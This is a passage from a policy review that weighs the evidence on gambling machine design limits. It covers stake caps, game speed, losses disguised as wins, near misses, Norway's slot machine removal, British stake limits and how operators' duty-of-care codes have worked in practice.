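Blaszczynski and colleagues also warned that slower games might keep people at the machine longer, because slower players stayed longer when the analysis held the number of bets constant. But that result is simple arithmetic, since 200 bets take about 27 minutes at eight seconds a bet and 17 minutes at five. It is no reason to think that people would make as many bets on a slower machine.

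In the machine logs, all three changes significantly reduced the money put in, which seems to contradict the observations. On machines with a single change, it fell by 38% for the lower maximum, 24% for the longer game and 49% for the limit on notes. However, players who disliked a modified machine could move to an otherwise identical standard one nearby. Blaszczynski and colleagues therefore treat the logs as a measure of which machines people preferred. A statewide rule would remove the nearby standard machines, but not those in other states or on phones.

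Players switching machines could also explain the shorter play on $1 machines. Sharpe and colleagues think this unlikely because similar numbers of people played the modified and unmodified versions, but the heaviest bettors could still have switched. They acknowledge that settling the question would require comparing a venue where every machine had been modified with a matched venue where none had.

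Research assistants also noticed that many of the heavy gamblers who came every night refused to take part, and those who agreed may have restrained themselves with an observer beside them. Too few problem gamblers played the modified machines for a separate analysis. Nobody tracked the players' gambling afterwards, so a person who lost $5 less at the Pirates machine may have lost that money elsewhere the same evening.

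The NSW Gaming Industry Operators group, which funded the research, had a lot to lose from the proposals. Two of the seven hotels left the experiment after five days, mainly over lost revenue. The group also recommended testing a one-cent game, whose players may make fewer large bets than people on other machines. But the research agreement gave the university ownership of the data and required it to make its reports public. The finding in favour of the $1 maximum is somewhat more credible because it went against the funder's interest. The findings against slower games and smaller notes deserve more suspicion because they suited the industry. The group's submission reviewing the research included a section headed "Very Limited Potential Impact on Problem Gambling".

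### Speed of play

Fast games are often associated with gambling problems, and people in treatment frequently blame rapid games, especially machines. But Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, call the relationship "largely correlational". Speed may cause problems, people who already have problems may seek out fast games, or both.

Fast games could plausibly do harm by leaving players little time to notice a loss and reconsider, and by absorbing them in a steady rhythm until they stop paying attention to anything else. In experiments by Corr and Thompson, problem gamblers who had to pause for five seconds between bets did not persist longer than other people. Harris and Griffiths point out that the pause may have helped them think or just made the game duller. Which explanation is right matters less to a regulator than to a psychologist, because a duller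 game may also be safer.

The review covers research from 1991 to 2016 and includes nine experiments. Two come from the Sydney project, and another measured only how fast people chose to play. The other six took place in laboratories, mostly with small groups.

In Australia, Delfabbro and colleagues asked 24 gamblers to play simulated machines that took 3.5 or 5 seconds a game, for three minutes each, and then to continue on whichever they liked. Players preferred the faster machines and played more games on them, but spent no more money. Ladouceur and Sévigny gave 43 occasional gamblers in Quebec a game lasting either 5 or 15 seconds. The fast group played more games than the slow group, and underestimated how many, but spent about the same amount of time and money. Unlike the people a speed limit is meant to protect, these participants gambled only about once every two months and rated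 their motivation to continue at roughly 2.5 out of 10.

Linnet and colleagues tested the speeds closest to Britain's 2.5-second minimum for online slots. They compared two-second and three-second games on a commercial machine in Denmark, with 15 pathological gamblers and 15 people without gambling problems. Nine of the pathological gamblers kept playing the faster game until someone told them to stop, and six did so with the slower one. Among the people without problems, one kept playing the faster game and three the slower one. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only for the two-second game, but it depends on a handful of people, and the researchers could not control how much each version paid out.

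In an experiment by Chóliz in Spain, ten patients in treatment for gambling played an average of 56 games when results came after two seconds and 39 when they came after ten. Waiting for results alone took just under two minutes in the fast version and six and a half in the slow one. The patients therefore apparently compensated in part for the delay by playing for longer, though they still played fewer games. With only ten patients, this evidence is only suggestive.

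Faster games may lead some players to bet more. Mentzoni and colleagues had 62 Norwegian students play with delays of 0.4, 1.7 or 3 seconds. They found no overall effect on the average bet, but students with some gambling problems bet more than the rest at the shortest delay. The analysis excluded the three students with the most serious problems.

Harris and Griffiths conclude that faster games generally encourage more bets and longer play, and make stopping harder, especially for problem gamblers. This fairly describes the trend, but the individual results are weaker. People almost automatically place more bets when each takes less time, and several experiments found no difference in money spent. The evidence that players prefer fast games is much stronger than the evidence that speed affects their losses.

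### Losses disguised as wins

A loss disguised as a win can occur on machines that accept bets on many lines of symbols at once. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a player who bets five credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in all, and gets 30 back from one or two of them. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine flashes and plays the music of a win. If the player counts the spin as a win, the game seems to pay out more often than it does, and continuing to play seems more attractive.

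Researchers have good evidence that losses disguised as wins confuse players. *Cue the sad trombone* (Myles, Bennett and Newall, 2026) summarizes several randomized experiments in which people overestimated how often they won when a simulated machine included these outcomes, but judged fairly accurately when it didn't. A short explanatory video prevents the mistake. Leino and colleagues found in real gambling records that players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a plain one, although records alone are not enough to establish that the disguise was the reason.

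The physical evidence is less consistent. In some experiments, arousal or reward-related brain activity resembled the response to a true win. Peterburs and colleagues looked for such responses but did not find them, and neither did Lole and colleagues.

Sound helps disguise losses as wins. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, people played with and without winning sounds and could win real money. They overestimated how often they had won, and the sounds made them overestimate more. Most people preferred playing with the sounds. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after both disguised and ordinary losses. They measured the pause before each new spin, which tends to be longer after a win. With the negative sound, players' pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

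Removing the sound may not be enough to stop players from mistaking losses for wins. In an earlier experiment by Dixon and colleagues, it reduced these mistakes only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Players also make the mistake in experiments where no outcome has any sound. Presumably they see credits arriving and don't subtract the bet.

Since 2021, British rules have banned celebratory effects in online slots when the return is no larger than the stake. To test compliance, Myles and colleagues placed 1,904 bets on 26 popular slots through one large operator's website in February and March 2024. The bets produced 203 genuine wins and 197 returns smaller than the stake. A player who mistook all of these smaller returns for wins would think 21% of spins had won, instead of the actual 11%.

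In 17 of the 26 games, a return below the stake triggered sounds that the game also used for wins. Some games played the full winning sequence after a real win and only its final chime after a partial return. In several others, wins and partial returns sounded the same. The researchers judged the partial-return sounds celebratory in 18 games, then tested this judgement on 400 British people who had played online slots. The participants classified recordings from the games alongside reference sounds, including a car horn and the coin noise from *Super Mario Bros*. On average, they heard 15 of the 19 partial-return sounds as good news.

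The study tested whether people who play slots find the sounds celebratory when they hear them out of context. It did not test whether the sounds mislead people during play or cause harm. It does show how easily a rule about presentation can go wrong. The official guidance defines celebration as using effects "associated with a win", so an operator can comply by choosing a different cheerful noise. The guidance also calls for a brief sound after every return, so the three games that used silence conflict with its wording.

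Myles and colleagues would prefer regulators to ban sounds after partial returns, or to require the same negative sound as after any other loss, along with a clear display of the net result. They sensibly want regulators to test these ideas first, since a clearer view of losses might encourage some people to chase them.

### Near misses and on-screen totals

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a winning one, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Designers can make near misses common by weighting the list of symbols that determines where each reel stops. Suppose the list for the last reel has 64 positions, with one for the jackpot symbol and six for each of the blanks on either side of it. The jackpot symbol will then stop just above or below the line 12 times as often as it lands on the line. The player may feel encouraged to try again, although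 the next spin has the same odds.

Barton and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of near misses. Of 11 that measured sweat on the skin, a standard sign of arousal, ten found large responses. Nine reported an effect on people's motivation to play or on their persistence. Yet people often rated near misses as less pleasant than ordinary losses. A feature can apparently make someone want to continue without making the game more enjoyable, much as moreish content does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

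Other findings conflict. Wohl and Enzle found that people felt luckier after nearly landing a big prize on a wheel of fortune, but Wu and colleagues, using the same kind of task, found that people felt less lucky. Clark and colleagues found that near misses had no effect on how strongly people expected to win. In two further experiments, players could not tell which machines produced more near misses. Barton and colleagues still consider Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses justified. The evidence supports an effect of near misses on arousal and motivation, but there is much less evidence on whether such a ban would reduce anyone's losses.

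Information on the screen might counteract some of these effects. Loba and colleagues had 29 pathological gamblers and 31 other regular players in Canada try machines with various features switched on and off. Sharpe and colleagues report that the pathological gamblers were unwilling to play again when the screen showed a running total in cash. Delfabbro and colleagues found that showing dollars instead of credits made no significant difference to excitement or preference. The two results are compatible, because a running total gives players more information than a change of units. Loba and colleagues also varied a stop button, which lets players halt the reels themselves, but they changed several features together, so their experiment cannot isolate the button's effect.

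### Which limits have causal support

Nearly all of these experiments measured minutes played, bets, money lost in a session, or how people felt about a game. Gambling harm means debts, damaged relationships and distress, which build up over months. A laboratory session with a few dollars at stake can show that a feature confuses people, but not that it causes these harms. Blaszczynski (2013), in *A Critical Examination of the Link Between Gaming Machines and Gambling-Related Harm*, considered the association between machines and harm irrefutable, but judged the evidence inconclusive on exactly how the machines' features cause gambling disorders.

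Lowering the maximum bet has the best support as a way to limit losses, because people lost less under it when playing with their own money in real venues. However, that support comes from a single industry-funded experiment in which players could move to another machine. Repeated experiments show that losses disguised as wins mislead people and that better information corrects them, but the claim that people lose more money because they miscount their wins is mostly inference. The evidence that the feature misleads people is enough to justify a rule against deception, because a regulator need not prove financial harm for such a rule.

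The case for speed limits rests more on plausibility. Slower games are less exciting and allow fewer bets in a given time, but the experiments give no reliable estimate of how much money speed limits save players. The case for banning near misses is similar, since there is decent evidence that they have a psychological effect but little evidence about losses. The case for limiting large notes is the weakest, because players can get around the limit by using smaller denominations.

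A government might reasonably act before the evidence improves. The Productivity Commission estimated that problem gambling costs Australia at least $4.7 billion a year in social costs, and argued that even modestly effective measures would often be worthwhile. It saw "strong grounds" for a maximum bet of around $1, partly because recreational gamblers typically play at low intensity and would notice little difference.

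## What happened when governments changed the machines

Players in the Sydney experiment could switch to unmodified machines. A national rule removes that option, so it is a better test of whether losses fall or only move elsewhere. But governments usually change several things at once and rarely keep a similar group of players under the old rule for comparison.

### Norway removes its slot machines

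In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations, run by more than 100 private operators. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes how the country got rid of them. As concern about addiction grew, the government decided to give the state-owned company Norsk Tipping a monopoly, and the private operators sued. While the case was in the courts, the government banned banknote payments on the machines from 1 July 2006. It then won in the Supreme Court, and the machines were removed at the end of June 2007. Norsk Tipping introduced replacements mainly from 2009.

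Because of the lawsuit, these changes came at least a year apart, which makes their effects easier to distinguish. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits* (2009), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, lists the amounts staked each year. The table gives them in billions of kroner, excluding bets on foreign websites.

| Year | Slot machines | Bingo | Other games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
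| 2005 | 27.8 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 42.4 |
| 2006 | 23.2 | 2.1 | 12.9 | 38.2 |
| 2007 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| 2008 | 0 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| 2009 | 1.7 (new terminals) | 4.9 | 15.0 | 21.6 |

The banknote ban changed how people paid but left the machines with the same owners. It also prohibited change machines on the same premises, so swapping a note for coins took some effort. In the first half of 2007, players staked 10.4 billion kroner, a quarter less than in an average half-year of 2005. Some of that fall may have occurred because owners withdrew machines early.

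Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, surveyed about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in each of the years 2004, 2005 and 2006. Nothing changed significantly between the first two surveys. After Norway banned banknotes in slot machines, pupils played the machines 20% less often, and the share with gambling problems also fell by 20%. According to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a later analysis found that the proportion who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. Hansen and Rossow's study had no comparison country, but the stable figures before the ban make coincidence less likely. Rossow (2014), in *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*, reports no change in problem gambling among adults after the ban.

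Australia's Northern Territory made the opposite change. In May 2013 it allowed machines in pubs and clubs to take banknotes and raised the amount a player could load at one time from $250 to $1,000. In *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses*, Stevens and Livingstone (2019) compared these venues with the territory's two casinos, where machines had always taken notes. Adjusted for inflation, losses in pubs and clubs rose from $65 million in 2013 to $85 million in 2015, while casino losses stayed at about $80 million. Losses in pubs and clubs reached $96 million in 2017, but by then the territory had also allowed these venues to install more machines.

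Limits on cash look more useful in both cases than they did in Sydney, probably because a ban on all notes means players have to carry coins, whereas the Sydney machines still took small notes.

### What the removal achieved, and for whom

Engebø and colleagues analysed telephone surveys of about 2,000 Norwegians a year. The table shows the estimated percentage who had taken part in each kind of gambling in the previous 12 months.

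| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bingo halls | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Foreign websites | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Slot machine play almost vanished, and play of other games rose by far less. Part of the overall fall in gambling may have happened anyway, since gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark. The surveys also had low response rates, about 10% in June 2010.

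The fall in stakes overstates the fall in losses, because slot machine players bet their winnings again and again. Total gambling losses in Norway fell by a third, from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines accounted for 45% of the 2005 losses, or about 5.3 billion, so losses on all other games must have risen by about 1.5 billion. If removing the machines caused that whole increase, other games replaced 28% of the machine losses. The clearest displacement was to bingo, where stakes doubled between 2005 and 2008 and halls still had games much like the old slot machines.

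Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a much steeper drop than the one in losses. This probably reflects a real decline in distress, although Rossow points out that interest in a helpline may also fade some years after it opens.

Survey results on problem gambling are less consistent. Engebø and colleagues report that the share of adults at moderate risk or worse on a standard questionnaire was 5.5% in 2005, 4.3% in 2007, 3.6% in 2008 and 4.4% in 2010, though the survey methods varied. SINTEF used a different questionnaire and found that 0.7% had gambling problems shortly before the removal and 0.8% a year after it. The sample included so few problem gamblers that only a halving or doubling of the rate would have been statistically significant, so this result is not evidence that the removal failed.

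Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 slot machine players from before the machines were removed until a few months afterward. The players gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. There was no sign that they had switched to other games or to illegal machines, and they also cut back on other kinds of gambling.

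Results were more mixed among people who already had serious gambling problems. SINTEF interviewed 22 former slot machine players who said they had, or had once had, a gambling problem. Nine had stopped or greatly reduced their gambling because of the removal, and five had stopped before it. The other eight gambled as much as before or more, on online slots, bingo machines, poker or bingo. The interviewees had answered newspaper advertisements, so these proportions may not be typical.

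Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that patients who came to a Bergen clinic after the removal were younger, gambled more online and had larger debts than earlier patients. The researchers Eli Torild Hellandsjø Bu and Arvid Skutle, who interviewed 99 patients, concluded that gambling had become a bigger problem than before. But the average patient would also look worse if the removal had cured many milder cases, and online gambling was growing anyway.

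### Did state ownership matter?

Norsk Tipping introduced only about a fifth as many terminals as there had been old machines. Players needed a personal card, which enforced a maximum loss and let them set lower limits or exclude themselves. Rossow reports that spending, helpline calls and adult gambling problems all rose after the new terminals arrived, but not to their earlier levels. The new owner, the redesign, the limits and the smaller number of machines were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. None of them caused the drop in losses by 2008, because it came before the new terminals.

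Finland is a useful comparison because its machines already belonged to a state monopoly, Veikkaus. According to *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025), Veikkaus had about 18,500 machines outside its own arcades in 2019, nearly as many as Norway's private companies had once run. They stood in grocery shops and bars, which received a share of the revenue. State ownership alone evidently does not lead to restraint, since the Finnish government had to steer its own company towards halving the number of machines.

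### British betting shops lose the £100 spin

Britain kept its machines in private hands and cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, which are touch-screen machines in betting shops, known mainly for roulette. On 1 April 2019 the limit fell from £100 to £2 per spin. The change needed only a software update, according to the Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change*.

In the year to March 2020, betting shops' machine revenue fell by 41%, from £1,826 million to £1,075 million, according to official figures in ConservativeHome (2020). The first pandemic lockdown covered only the last 11 days of that year, so it explains little of the fall.

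Revenue fell much less than the maximum stake, presumably because most bets had been well below £100. Operators also made up some of the loss with B3 machines, another legal category, which already had a £2 limit. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a commentator's blog, quotes official figures for betting shops from 2017/18 to 2021/22. Machines in the old high-stake category fell from 33,685 to seven, while B3 machines rose from 31 to 24,339. Revenue from the old category fell from £1.7 billion to almost nothing, but B3 revenue rose from £158 million to £1.1 billion, replacing more than half of what was lost. Total machine revenue was still 42% lower, although lockdowns affected 2021/22.

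Before the cut, the accountancy firm KPMG predicted in a report for the bookmakers' trade association that the number of betting shops could fall to 4,500. It fell from 8,320 before the cut to 7,681 a year later and 6,219 by 2021/22. The pandemic and customers' move online also contributed to the later closures.

Some former terminal players may have gone to other venues. *Changes in land-based gambling premises in London, Great Britain, 2020–2025* reports that London had 23 more arcades, 19 more bingo premises and 74 fewer betting shops at the end of those five years. These changes are consistent with players moving, but the counts start a year after the cut and don't show who visits the new premises.

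Two bookmakers tried to keep high stakes by launching new games that avoided the rule. Paddy Power's roulette-style Pick-n-36 had a maximum bet of £100, and Betfred's Virtual Cycling had a maximum of £500, according to SBC News' *UKGC forces Paddy Power & Betfred to terminate new retail games* (2019). Customers placed these bets over the counter, so the machine rules did not apply, as The Christian Institute's *Gambling firms pull ‘back-door’ FOBTs following backlash* explains. The Gambling Commission had written to bookmakers just before the cut to warn them against getting around it. After a further warning, both companies had withdrawn their games by 2 April, according to the Commission's *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers* (2019).

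The cap's wording would have allowed Betfred to take bets five times as large as the old maximum. The games disappeared because a regulator noticed them quickly and could threaten further action. A cap on a design parameter therefore needs a regulator that can act against substitutes the rule does not name. Outsiders may find such substitutes harder to spot in a feed or a chat companion than a new game in a betting shop.

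### Slower online slots

In October 2021 Britain required online slots to take at least 2.5 seconds per spin. It also banned autoplay, split-screen play, features that speed up the game and celebrations of returns no larger than the stake. Games had to display the time spent and the player's net position. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared data from a sample of operators for the six months before the changes with data for the six months after.

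| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense and that players had not raised their stakes to make up for slower games. The average session did become milder, falling from about 182 spins before the changes to 155 after them (total spins divided by sessions). But people played more sessions, so total spins rose by 2.5%. The number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%, and slots revenue kept growing. Some players may have divided the same amount of gambling into more visits.

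Even the milder sessions are hard to attribute to the rules, because the Gambling Commission had no comparison group. It acknowledges that many operators had adopted some of the changes voluntarily before they became compulsory, which would make the effect look smaller. Some operators had also introduced their own maximum stakes, which could explain the fall in large bets. Many players already took longer than 2.5 seconds a spin, so the speed limit did not affect them. Myles and colleagues found in 2024 that many games still played cheerful sounds after partial losses, so that part of the rules may never have been properly tested.

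The Commission was also judging its own policy, but it acknowledged that its surveys included too few problem gamblers to study separately in any depth, and that changes in the national health survey prevented it from comparing rates of problem gambling before and after the policy.

### The 2025 stake limits

The £5 maximum stake for online slots took effect on 9 April 2025, and the £2 maximum for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before either limit applied.

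Slots revenue rose by 12% to £773 million, the number of spins by 7% and the number of active accounts by 6%. Revenue per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but this may not show that the limits worked, because several operators had changed how they measured sessions. If what used to count as one long session now counts as two, revenue per session falls without anyone gambling less. The same problem affects the reported 12% drop in sessions longer than an hour.

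Revenue per spin, which does not depend on how operators define a session, rose from about 2.9p to 3.1p, and revenue per active account rose by roughly 6%. A cap on stakes should lower both figures if nothing else changes. The limits may have affected too few bets to change the totals much, since only 3.3% of stakes had exceeded even £2 after the 2021 changes. Other players may also have bet more, or operators may have recovered revenue by offering games with a lower return to player. The published totals cannot show whether any operator did so.

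Losses might have grown faster without the limits. From 28 February 2025, operators also had to start financial checks at a lower level of deposits, which makes the effect of the stake limits harder to isolate. The Gambling Commission's summary combines all ages, so it can't show whether the lower limit for young adults worked. The research organisation NatCen is evaluating the limits with operators' data, and the Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026. So far, there is no good evidence that the 2025 limits reduced total losses, although they must have reduced the most that a player can lose in a few minutes.

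### Where the gambling went

Buri and colleagues provide the best measurements of displacement, because Veikkaus records what identified players do across all its games. Between 2022 and 2023, some shops and bars closed their machines. The researchers compared people who had played at those locations with machine players who had not. Among those who had, stakes on machines fell by 15.5% and total stakes by 5.9%. About two-thirds of the play on the closed machines moved to other machines. On average, the researchers found no significant move to other kinds of gambling. The fifth of players who had staked the most did replace some of their machine play with other games, but their total stakes still fell.

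During the pandemic, from late 2020, Finland closed gambling machines in most regions but left them open in North Savo. In neighbouring Central Finland, where the machines were closed, total stakes fell by about 40% relative to North Savo, with no significant increase in online play on Veikkaus's own site. Once the machines reopened, gambling in Central Finland rose again to match the trend in North Savo.

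So players mostly replace one machine with another, and a rule that leaves plenty of machines nearby may achieve little. South Australia removed 2,168 machines, but gambling revenue rose, according to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*. *Using the Synthetic Control Method* reports that only 7.5% of 400 people surveyed had changed their gambling. The remaining machines presumably had enough idle time to absorb the extra play. Restricting one video app while leaving similar apps alone would be the same mistake with feeds.

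The first prediction from theory was that a cap would reduce what it limits, but that gamblers would compensate by switching to other games or playing longer. The evidence fits switching well. It was partial in Norway, Finland and British betting shops, and apparently complete in South Australia. There is much less support for longer play, since British online sessions became shorter after 2021. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* did find that people placed more bets in games with a lower maximum, but different people may choose those games. The British averages also cannot rule out longer play among the few customers who used to bet above the new limits. Testing that would require following those customers individually.

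Researchers know least about unlicensed gambling. The Gambling Commission found no evidence that the 2021 changes drove players to illegal sites, but it called the illegal market inherently difficult to measure. The law firm Harris Hagan reports that a later Commission survey found low and stable use of illegal sites in the overall population, but also a group of online gamblers who use them. In Finland, foreign sites take about half of all online gambling and are especially popular with heavy gamblers, but bets placed there do not appear in Veikkaus's records. Buri and colleagues checked Google searches for online casinos during the pandemic closures and saw no significant difference between the regions, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence. In Norway, the share of people using foreign sites rose by less than one percentage point after slot machines were removed, but a small number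 of heavy gamblers could move a lot of money abroad without changing that share much.

In 2014, Norway tried to win such players back when Norsk Tipping began to offer online casino games with compulsory loss limits. Participation in online casino games more than tripled, while use of foreign sites stayed about the same. Engebø and colleagues think the state's games may have kept use of foreign sites from growing, since online gambling was expanding across Europe. But they report that the share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2019. A safer product can still add to harm if it brings in people who would not otherwise have played.

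Norway also prevents operators from making up for lower stakes with faster games. *Limit-setting in online gambling* explains that the maximum stake in kroner is ten times the length of a game in seconds, up to 100 kroner. The maximum is 50 kroner for a five-second game and 25 for a 2.5-second game, so players can't stake more than 10 kroner a second. They can still lose more by playing longer, but on Norsk Tipping's games the separate limit on total losses eventually stops them.

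## How rules on gambling operators' conduct have worked

Software on Norway's state-run games stops players when they reach their loss limit. Few other governments require such a limit for everyone. Most rely more on the operator to notice that a customer is in trouble and intervene, usually at its own expense.

### What operators have to do

Codes of practice set out many of these duties. In the Australian state of Victoria, the regulator must approve a venue's code before the venue can hold a gambling machine licence. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's social responsibility codes are licence conditions. An operator that breaks one risks a fine, the loss of its licence or prosecution, as Bedford explains in *An Affordable Wager* (2023).

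| Duty | What the operator does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff intervention | Approaches customers who show signs of trouble | What they would have lost in the rest of the session |
| Self-exclusion | Refuses customers who have asked it to bar them | Everything they would have lost during the ban |
| Customer monitoring | Searches account records for signs of harm and acts on them | Losses of the customers it restricts |
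| Pre-commitment | Stops play at a limit set beforehand | Losses beyond the limit |
| Financial risk checks | Finds out whether high spenders have debts or defaults | Losses of customers who can't afford them |
| Limits on marketing | Sends no offers to people at risk and keeps bonuses within set terms | Bets that the offers would have attracted |

British rules for online operators are fairly demanding, judging by the extracts in the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026). Operators must monitor customers from the moment they open an account, including how long they play and how they behave as well as what they spend. Strong signs of harm must trigger automatic action. Staff must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision.

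Rules on marketing are often more precise. Since 19 January 2026, according to Harris Hagan, British operators can no longer offer promotions that mix different gambling products, and the wagering requirement, which is the number of times a customer must bet a bonus before withdrawing it, can't exceed 10. With a requirement of 50, a customer must place £500 of bets to withdraw a £10 bonus, and loses £25 on average at a 95% return to player. With a requirement of 10, the average loss is £5, which is less than the bonus. In September 2026 a House of Lords committee went much further and called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising (Dawson, 2026, *House of Lords committee calls for comprehensive ban on gambling ads*).

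### How much revenue comes from people with gambling problems

*Understanding the business versus care paradox in gambling venues*, an interview study, reports that almost half of gaming machine revenue comes from problem gamblers. In 2010, the Productivity Commission estimated the share in Australia at about 40%, within a range of 22% to 60%.

The range is wide because nobody observes the share directly. Researchers usually survey people about their spending and their gambling problems, then add up the spending of each group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 players have gambling problems and lose $10,000 a year each, while the other 950 lose $750 each. The 50 account for 41% of all losses. If half of those 50 refuse the survey, the estimate drops to 26%. People also forget or understate what they lose, and heavy gamblers may do so more than others.

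Even if problem gamblers provide only 22% of machine revenue, the lowest figure, a venue that persuaded all of them to stop would lose more than a fifth of its income from the machines. The British regulator acknowledges a similar conflict online. In *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026) writes for the Gambling Commission that high spenders are few but contribute a significant proportion of revenue. She expects the new financial checks to reduce revenue mainly because high spenders in financial difficulty will spend less.

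An operator that takes a duty of care seriously may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A stake cap also costs operators money, but it applies to all of them at once.

### What staff did in eleven Australian venues

In *Responsible gambling codes of conduct* (2017), Rintoul and colleagues compared what venues promised with what their staff did, studying all 11 clubs and hotels with gambling machines in two Melbourne neighbourhoods. They read the venues' codes, then visited each venue unannounced two to five times, occasionally playing the machines to avoid standing out. They also interviewed 40 local gamblers, chosen partly because they had current or past gambling problems, and 20 people who worked in venues, treatment or regulation.

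The venues generally displayed the notices and leaflets that their codes required. The codes also required staff to respond to signs of a gambling problem, which were almost always visible. People played two machines at once, bet more than $3 a spin, withdrew cash repeatedly and gambled through mealtimes. In 34 hours of observation, the researchers never saw a staff member approach a gambler to suggest slowing down or taking a break. Of the 36 gamblers they asked, 32 said no one had ever approached them about their gambling.

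Staff did approach gamblers for other reasons, often to bring free food and drinks to the machines. When a researcher tried to cash out a $60 win on paper, an attendant refused because the venue did this only for amounts above $200, and suggested she keep playing in case she won more. When a researcher's card failed at the cash desk, an employee suggested trying a slightly smaller withdrawal.

If staff had approached someone once every ten hours on average, 34 hours would pass without an approach only about 3% of the time. So approaches were probably rarer than that, at least at the times of the visits. Most visits were between 9 am and 8 pm on weekdays, and none were in the middle of the night, when the people still playing may be in most trouble. The researchers also could not follow individuals for long, whereas staff may know a regular customer well enough to judge that an approach would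 be pointless or unwelcome.

Gamblers disagreed about whether they wanted staff to approach them. One had often wished that someone would stop and ask if she needed help, while another said that an approach would be embarrassing. Staff also have reasons to hold back, including a reluctance to make what feels like a moral judgement about a customer. The codes may not help them much. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a review of research on venue employees, found that codes commonly told staff to look for risky gambling but much less often explained what to do next.

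Managers sometimes discouraged intervention as well. One employee told Rintoul and colleagues about a man who had withdrawn $200 three times in an hour. The employee knew that someone should speak to him, but the manager wanted the man to make another withdrawal. Victoria's regulator gave venues little reason to behave differently, since it reported issuing no formal warnings to the state's more than 500 operators in 2015–16.

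A change to Victoria's cash withdrawal rules had already tested staff judgement against a fixed limit, though not by design. Until 2012, cash machines in gambling venues limited each person to $400 a day. The state then removed the machines but allowed venues to pay out up to $200 per card transaction at a staffed counter, with no daily limit. Supporters argued that facing an employee would deter repeated withdrawals and give staff a chance to intervene.

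Spending on gambling machines fell by 9% in real terms after the change, so the extra effort may have deterred some people. But it did not stop heavy gamblers, for whom the employee at the counter was a poor substitute for the old limit. One interviewee had gone through $1,000 in a session using the counter, which the limit would have prevented unless she went to another venue. A venue professional described customers coming back eight, nine or ten times.

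### Crown and Star

Large casinos can afford specialist staff and surveillance, so they should find these duties easier to meet than a suburban pub does. In 2021 the Victorian Royal Commission on Crown Melbourne concluded that nothing could be further from the truth than the casino's long-standing claim to have the world's best approach to problem gambling. It heard from people whose lives gambling had ruined, and who might have fared better if staff had followed Crown's own Gambling Code. Crown had let customers gamble for up to 24 hours without a break, as Godde reports in *Cards fall Crown's way in casino licence ruling*. The regulator later judged Crown suitable to keep the state's only casino licence.

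Two inquiries in New South Wales, led by the lawyer Adam Bell in 2022 and 2024, found Star unsuitable to run its Sydney casino. The second found that staff had falsified records of welfare checks on gamblers, so an inspector who only counted the records would have wrongly concluded that the duty was working.

### British penalties and repeat failures

Britain enforces duties of care more actively than Victoria did in 2015–16. *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists action against 13 operators between May and December 2025. Seven of the cases involved poor customer monitoring or intervention, and at least four of the 13 operators had faced action before.

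| Business | Earlier penalties | Later penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 32Red and Unibet | £2m in 2018 (32Red), £7.1m in 2023 (both) | £10m in 2025 (Unibet) |
| Sky Betting and Gaming | £1m in 2018 | £1.17m in 2022 |
| Betfred online | £2.87m in 2022 | £900,000 in 2026 |
| Betfred shops | £3.25m in 2023 | £825,000 in 2025 |

Most of these penalties, though not Sky's, also covered weak controls on money laundering, so they reflect more than how operators treated vulnerable customers.

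From 2014 to 2017, the gambling operator 32Red let one customer deposit £758,000 despite at least 22 signs of a gambling problem, according to the Gambling Commission's *32Red to pay £2m penalty package for failing to protect a consumer* (2018). The customer told staff about spending too much, and the company responded with free bonuses.

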